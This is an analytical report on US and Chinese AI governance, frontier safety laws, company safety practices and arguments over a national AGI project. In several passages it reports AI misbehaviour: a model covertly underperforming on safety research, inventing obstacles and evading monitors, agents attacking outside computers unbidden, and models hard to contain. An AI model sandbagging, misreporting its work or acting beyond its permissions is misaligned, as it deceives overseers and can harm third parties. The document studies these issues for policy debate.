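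Beijing spends more on chips and capital for AI. In January 2025 it set up a national fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) to invest in AI companies, on top of its much larger funds for chipmakers.

Officials have also steered companies toward Chinese chips, and at least once this seems to have slowed a leading laboratory. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei processors. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model was late. Such a policy may well make China stronger in ten years while slowing its best laboratory now. An elected government that subsidizes domestic suppliers faces the same trade-off.

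China's travel limits on AI researchers and entrepreneurs have no close American counterpart. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading figures in both groups to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Lind's smart authoritarianism depends on letting scientists travel, so these rules are a sign that the party now puts more weight on preventing leaks than on gaining knowledge from abroad.

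On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, though foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* adds that the draft exempts technology already released as open source and promises simpler licensing for later open-source releases. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk. Both governments used export law in 2026 to control their own AI companies, but China first published a draft list with exemptions, while the US made Anthropic withdraw models already on sale.

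### Two kinds of safety law

American law on frontier AI comes mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but from 2028 it will also require a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes as a first among the states.

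None of the three has a state official approve a model before its release. They rely on outsiders to read what the companies publish. California's law also has a gap its drafters may not have expected, because it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. At the federal level, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has published recommended practices for handling incidents during training and testing, but companies may ignore them.

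China requires official approval for generative AI offered to the public. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess the security of these services and file them with the internet regulator, which had registered 302 by the end of 2024. Under a technical standard, the company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", and the rest include discrimination, business violations and breaches of privacy. An assistant that criticizes the Communist Party would fail, but the standard gives much less weight to whether a model can help someone break into a power company's network.

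CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in 2025, found both censorship and weak security. Screening before release is a stronger tool than disclosure, but it can stop only the dangers that screeners look for, and Chinese screeners had mostly looked for political ones.

Chinese officials have started to consider the larger dangers of AI. The second version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the use of AI to help make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is guidance and sets no penalties. The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework in July 2025, with "red lines" that a model must never cross and "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and American models and reported that some had crossed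 yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. The laboratory cannot make Moonshot or DeepSeek follow the framework.

### How the companies behave

In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep lasting limits on the models that are best at hacking and require organizations to register to use them, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. In October, Moonshot said it had deliberately limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). These are real precautions, and no published Chinese law seems to have required them. They came just after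 foreign governments began publishing alarming test results. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models.

The main difference in risk is that nobody can recall an open-weight model. The Commerce Department was able to get Fable 5 off the market in June because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If officials in Beijing had been equally worried about GLM-5.2 a month after its release, they could have done nothing about the copies already on other people's machines, whose owners can also strip out the safeguards. Publishing weights is more a commercial strategy than a trait of autocracy, since it wins users for companies that are behind and short of chips. OpenAI, Mistral and Meta have also done it.

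The best-known independent rating is the *AI Safety Index* of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No company in either country did better than a D on plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people.

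Companies score higher on the index if they publish policies and answer questionnaires, which is less common in China, and they get little credit for following Chinese rules that don't apply to American companies. Correcting for this might raise the Chinese companies' grades somewhat. Even without a correction, two of the five American companies scored no higher than the leading Chinese ones, so a company's location is a poor guide to how carefully it works.

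### What openness reveals, and what it has not stopped

Outsiders know much about the dangers of American AI because Americans discuss them publicly. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In an autocracy, making such a public demand from inside the country's most important industry could end a career. The engineers who doubted Challenger's seals were also free to object, but only managers heard their objections before the launch.

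OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers presented matched coding tasks as safety research, compared with about 16% when they presented them as work on making AI more capable. An earlier model showed essentially no gap. The company's automated monitors mostly missed the problem, which staff noticed when the model abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles. OpenAI has not found the exact cause.

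A fault like this would damage a program under any government, because its leaders would think they were getting honest safety research when they weren't. The effect is similar to that of frightened officials sending false reports to a dictator, but this fault doesn't depend on fear. Chinese developers train their models by broadly similar methods and may have the same fault. None has published a comparable finding, either because the fault has not appeared in their models, because nobody has looked for it, or because nobody has reported it.

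American companies have not stopped after learning of a danger. Axios reported on November 24 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to end. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

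By then the companies' record gave reason for doubt. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported him. She observes that all three companies kept releasing models rapidly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Argon in October. Each company can truthfully say that its rivals would pass it if it paused alone, and free speech does not change that. Vaughan found that people at NASA could know about a fault and discuss it openly, yet still continue flights.

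Openness may work more slowly, through voters and legislatures. The new laws in New York and Illinois came after years of public argument over AI risks, and Congress could still act on the employees' letter. But that process took decades after the American eugenics laws, and AI companies now release major models every few weeks.

### What outsiders cannot see in China

Outsiders can study China's open-weight models more closely than America's best models, because anyone with enough computing power can run and examine them. Foreign governments found the weak safeguards in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 without asking Beijing for permission. The American scientists who investigated the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak had much less access and had to rely partly on gravestones for evidence.

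The organizations behind the models are much harder to study. Foreigners don't know how many Chinese engineers have warned their managers about a model, or what happened to those who did. Companies file their security assessments with the regulator, but the public cannot read them. Nobody has published a reliable count of AI accidents at Chinese laboratories, and a low count would be weak evidence of safety, as it was in the Soviet Union.

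Some of China's computing power is also hidden. Smuggled chips don't appear in official trade figures, and Chinese companies rent computers in other countries. Military laboratories could be working on systems that no outsider has tested. A secret national program to build AGI would probably leave traces, such as very large purchases of chips and electricity or well-known researchers who stop publishing. Analysts have found no sign that Beijing is pooling the country's computing power for such a program, but they could be missing one, just as American officials were surprised by the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

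Outsiders also have an incomplete view of American AI, including the strongest models inside OpenAI and Anthropic. But some of these companies' employees talk to reporters, and California law protects those who report serious dangers. To learn about Chinese AI, foreigners depend much more on the models that companies choose to give away. If companies stop doing so because of the final export rules, or because they decide to sell their best models instead, outsiders will lose most of what they can now learn about how capable and safe Chinese AI is.

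## Arguments and models about a nationalized AGI project

Neither the United States nor China has nationalized AGI development, so the arguments about doing so rest on forecasts, models and analogies with earlier programs. Most concern an American project, partly because American companies are ahead and partly because, of the two countries, only the United States allows open debate on the question.

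### The forecast of a government takeover

The best-known forecast is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He assumes that AI will soon be far smarter than people, and that a lead of a few months could then decide a war. He reasons that once officials see this, they won't leave the technology to start-ups. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be literally nationalized.

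He also thinks such a project would be the least bad option. A private company probably can't stop Chinese spies from stealing its models, and no chief executive should command something more powerful than a nuclear arsenal. Competing companies would also struggle to agree to use part of America's lead to improve safety.

His forecast has been partly right so far. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to alarm Washington around 2026 or 2027. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers without being asked to. But in September the White House settled for the voluntary accord with six companies, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). His deadline is still at least a year away.

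The forecast's weak point is that similar premises have not led to such projects for other technologies. Electricity spread quickly, made countries that had it much stronger and became essential to every modern army, but no government moved its electrical engineers to a secret site. Steel and computers have a similar history. Armed forces buy them from an open industry and keep only the last steps secret, such as the design of a bomber. Governments control an unusually large share of the supply chain for nuclear weapons.

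The forecast therefore depends on whether an advanced AI model is more like a bomb or like electricity. If an army has to add secret data, special tools and trained staff before a model is useful in war, it can protect those additions and leave the rest of the industry alone. This argument gets weaker as models improve, because a model that could do any mental work could do much of the adapting itself. A thief can also copy a model, but not a power station. This is a strong reason to guard models closely, but a government can require private companies to do so without merging them.

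### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares a single Western project with several competing ones. Combining the companies' computing power could lengthen the American lead, and a longer lead would make it easier to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. But the paper lists several ways this could fail. China might centralize too, perhaps more efficiently. A merged project would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas. And politicians who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it harder to stop and test a dangerous model, even with a comfortable lead.

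The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems for spies to break into, and the government would protect it better, but it would also be a more tempting target.

Forethought worries most that a single project would put too much power in too few hands. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to others, and few outsiders would have the skill to notice if someone had secretly trained those systems to obey one person or faction. That would make a coup easier. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing is "probably net bad", but warns against confidence either way.

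Aschenbrenner responds to the danger of a coup by arguing that the American armed forces could already seize power, but courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent it. But refusing orders can stop a coup because the coup needs soldiers' cooperation. If AI did the soldiers' work, that safeguard would be much weaker, whether a company or the government owned the AI.

### Apollo instead of Manhattan

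A national AGI program can be public. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose the Apollo program as a better model than the Manhattan Project because Apollo was public and civilian. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. By their figures, the two programs each cost about 0.4% of national income a year, or $100 billion today.

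They argue that a secret military project would make Americans distrust AI, just as the association with nuclear weapons made them distrust nuclear power. They also think a race to build the largest data centers and power stations would favor China, which was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. They reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" because they expect countries to gain most by using AI widely. The program they propose would fund safety research, alternative technical approaches and new power stations, and would teach people to use AI.

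The argument about trust is persuasive, but the comparison with Apollo is less so. NASA could coordinate hundreds of organizations because they all worked toward one goal that anyone could check. A program to spread AI through schools, hospitals and small businesses has no such goal and resembles the broad industrial plans that have had mixed results in China and elsewhere.

### The case for public ownership

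Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects to public ownership in any form. He argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work, and that officials who owned AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches survived. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. He criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the large AI companies. He also criticizes the Trump administration, whose officials have reportedly discussed taking shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or part of their profits.

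Economists have a more careful argument for public ownership than Thierer's account suggests. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked when a state should provide a service itself instead of hiring a contractor. No contract can specify every aspect of quality, so a private contractor can profit by cutting aspects the contract leaves out. A public manager, who doesn't keep the savings, has less reason to make such cuts but also less reason to innovate. Public ownership is therefore better when these cuts could do great harm and innovation matters little.

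AI safety clearly meets the condition about harm, because nobody can list in advance everything that makes a powerful model safe. It doesn't meet the condition about innovation, because making such models safe still requires new ideas. The argument would be stronger if researchers found reliable safety methods and the remaining problem was that companies were tempted to skip them.

A half share of the kind Sanders proposes might leave the companies competing, so Thierer's point about discovery applies less to it than to a merger. The more serious problem is a conflict of interest, because a government that received half the profits would lose money every time it delayed a dangerous model.

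### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how a race to build the first powerful AI could make teams careless. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

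Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility toward the rival. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and that hostility is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by cutting its own to just under 0.4. Winning that way is worth almost 0.4 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it races. Now suppose the leader cuts its safety to 0.4. The follower would have to go below 0.2 to win, which is worth less than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win. The follower gives up, and the leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, up to a maximum of 1:

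leader's safety = lead ÷ hostility

The risk would fall to 20% if the lead were 0.4 instead of 0.2, and would rise to 80% if hostility were 1 instead of 0.5.

The table gives the average chance of disaster across every possible set of capabilities, calculated using the model's formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
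|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Only comparisons between these percentages are useful, because nobody knows the real values of μ or *e*. More hostility between teams raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The risk is lower when teams know less about how they compare, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take chances. A larger μ, which means skill matters more relative to cutting corners, lowers the risk in every version.

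Regime type doesn't appear in the model's formulas. It can matter only by changing how hostile the teams are, what they know and how far ahead the leader is. Two dictatorships that hate each other would race as dangerously as a dictatorship and a democracy that do. Rivals can learn more about a democracy's program because it is more open, which in this model often makes the race more dangerous. In practice, secrecy may help less than the model implies, because teams that can't see each other's progress may assume the worst. In World War II, for example, American scientists hurried to beat a German bomb project that never got beyond research.

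Nationalization would change the number of teams. Suppose one Chinese team faces four American companies, each team knows the others' capabilities, and hostility is 0.5. Merging the American companies cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. But if the merger makes both sides see the race as a military contest and raises hostility to 1, the risk returns to 67%.

### Would an American project provoke a Chinese one?

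Many critics of a national AGI project think it would provoke dangerous competition between countries. Chessen and Martell warn that language borrowed from the Manhattan Project could start a militarized race. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would make nuclear relations less stable and leave less time for safety research, and that the winner might not dominate the losers. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that some Americans want. A government that expected a rival to gain such an advantage would have a reason to sabotage the rival's data centers first.

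Supporters reply that China will try to build powerful AI whatever Washington does, and that losing would be worse. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says AI will soon make it possible to repress people on an unprecedented scale and to shift the balance of power among nations. Bauschard thinks advocates of an American lead have asserted this danger more than demonstrated it. They rarely explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and allies also matter.

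The Cold War suggests that rivals respond more to each other's successes than to each other's plans. Soviet leaders had spies' reports on the American bomb but treated their own bomb project as urgent only after Hiroshima, and they took more than three years to respond to President Kennedy's commitment to land on the Moon. An American AGI project might likewise draw little response until it produced something alarming. But AI companies release striking new products every few weeks, so Beijing would probably soon have a reason to act.

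Recent evidence on how China would react to a U.S. national AI project is mixed. Congress has not funded the project proposed by the U.S.-China Commission, and analysts have seen no sign of a Chinese equivalent. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also urged Washington to keep advanced chips from China. China's commerce ministry objected within two days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Yet when Xi Jinping visited the United States later that month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Beijing seems to resent attempts to hold it back but is willing to talk about accidents. If so, a project accompanied by tighter chip controls and talk of victory would provoke Beijing much more than one that shared its safety findings.

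### Would an autocrat be more careful?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team understands how dangerous its AI is. Real governments may not, and there are good arguments both that autocrats would be more careful than democracies and that they would be less careful.

An autocrat has a lot to lose from an AGI that nobody controls, because a fallen dictator may go to prison or die, while a defeated president can retire. Autocrats usually restrict whatever threatens their power, and China already tests chatbots for political loyalty before the public can use them. The Chinese government can also halt a company without fighting it in court, as it did with Ant Group.

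But the same fear could make an autocrat want powerful AI more, because an army of obedient machines would not desert him as officials and soldiers can. He would still need to find out if the machines were less obedient than they seemed. An engineer who doubted the obedience of the ruler's most prized AI would have even more reason to keep quiet than the Iraqi who was afraid to give an honest date for a centrifuge.

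Both arguments fit into one formula:

chance of stopping a dangerous project = chance that a warning arrives × chance that the ruler acts on it

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an autocrat hears 30% of the warnings about dangerous projects and acts on 90% of those, while an elected government hears 80% and acts on 35%. The autocrat would stop 27% of dangerous projects and the elected government 28%. An autocrat's fear of losing control could therefore make up for poor information, and an elected government would benefit little from better information if it often failed to act on it.

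There is stronger historical evidence that autocracies block warnings than that they are cautious. Autocrats have been quick to suppress books, networks and companies that threatened them politically, but slow to notice faults in reactors and rockets. How careful they would be with AGI may depend on whether they see loss of control as a political threat or leave it to engineers. A party-based autocracy should be more likely than a personalist one to learn of a problem in time.

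### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei wants governments to control the speed of AI development without running it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the attacks by OpenAI's agents showed what a badly behaved swarm of agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

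His plan had three steps. First, every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest American AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

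In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (late November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases that put the public at too much risk. It would also make companies wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

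Many critics consider the plan too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports most of the proposed law but doubts that it would provide enough time. His group, the AI Futures Project, modeled a 60- to 90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027. In the model, the median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for the automation of nearly all office work. With the 14-day version, the median delays were about two and four weeks, respectively. All these estimates have a wide margin of error. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause now and negotiate a joint slowdown with China.

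In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Other critics question who should be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks obey their supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. The November proposal would partly address this objection by making evaluators compulsory and letting officials block a model.

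David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes an approval system and would rely on lawsuits over harm instead (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei wants to keep such lawsuits but says they aren't enough, and Mowshowitz agrees (2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Lawsuits can't do much about a disaster that bankrupts the company or kills the people who would have sued.

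The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies cannot govern a danger that crosses every border, and wants the United Nations to develop ways of verifying what countries build. China has little reason to accept limits written by companies that also lobby to block its access to chips. But a system that includes both the United States and China would take years to negotiate, while the law Amodei proposes could start with a vote in Congress. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

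### What a democracy would lose

A merged national project would remove some of the features that help a democracy notice its mistakes, whereas pacing would keep several companies and a government that can say no to them.

Employees of AI companies can quit and publicly explain why. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a public post that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The post had 172 million views. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) traces that month's debate to his resignation. Shultz (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned. The timing doesn't prove that Coxon prompted the call, but his warning clearly reached both the industry's leaders and its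 critics.

Aschenbrenner expects researchers in a government project to face strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Under such rules, a warning from Manhattan Project scientists never reached President Truman. In July 1945 some 70 of them signed a petition, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, that urged him not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms. The government kept the petition secret for years. Although the United States was a democracy, voters and most of Congress could not object to the project because they did not know it existed.

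Rival companies also check one another. They can test each other's products and hire each other's unhappy staff, and some publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors. But competition also pushes them to release models too soon, so merging the companies would remove both a safeguard and a danger. Whether the safeguard or the danger matters more depends partly on regulation, because a law that made every company wait before releasing a model would reduce the pressure to rush while leaving rivals free to expose one another's mistakes.

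Researchers would also publish less, though here secrecy has a benefit, because methods that American researchers publish also help China and a stolen model could help terrorists. A government could keep model weights and dangerous details secret while still publishing accidents, test results and safety methods. Secret programs have seldom done this, because the officials who decide what to classify are often the ones an accident would embarrass.

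Careful design could preserve some of these checks. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, and Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Forethought also points out that such rules are easier to abandon than real competition, because a company that stops competing goes out of business, while an official who ignores a rule may face no penalty. The American nuclear program did keep some rivalry for decades. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos, so the country had a second team with the clearance and skill to criticize the first team's work.
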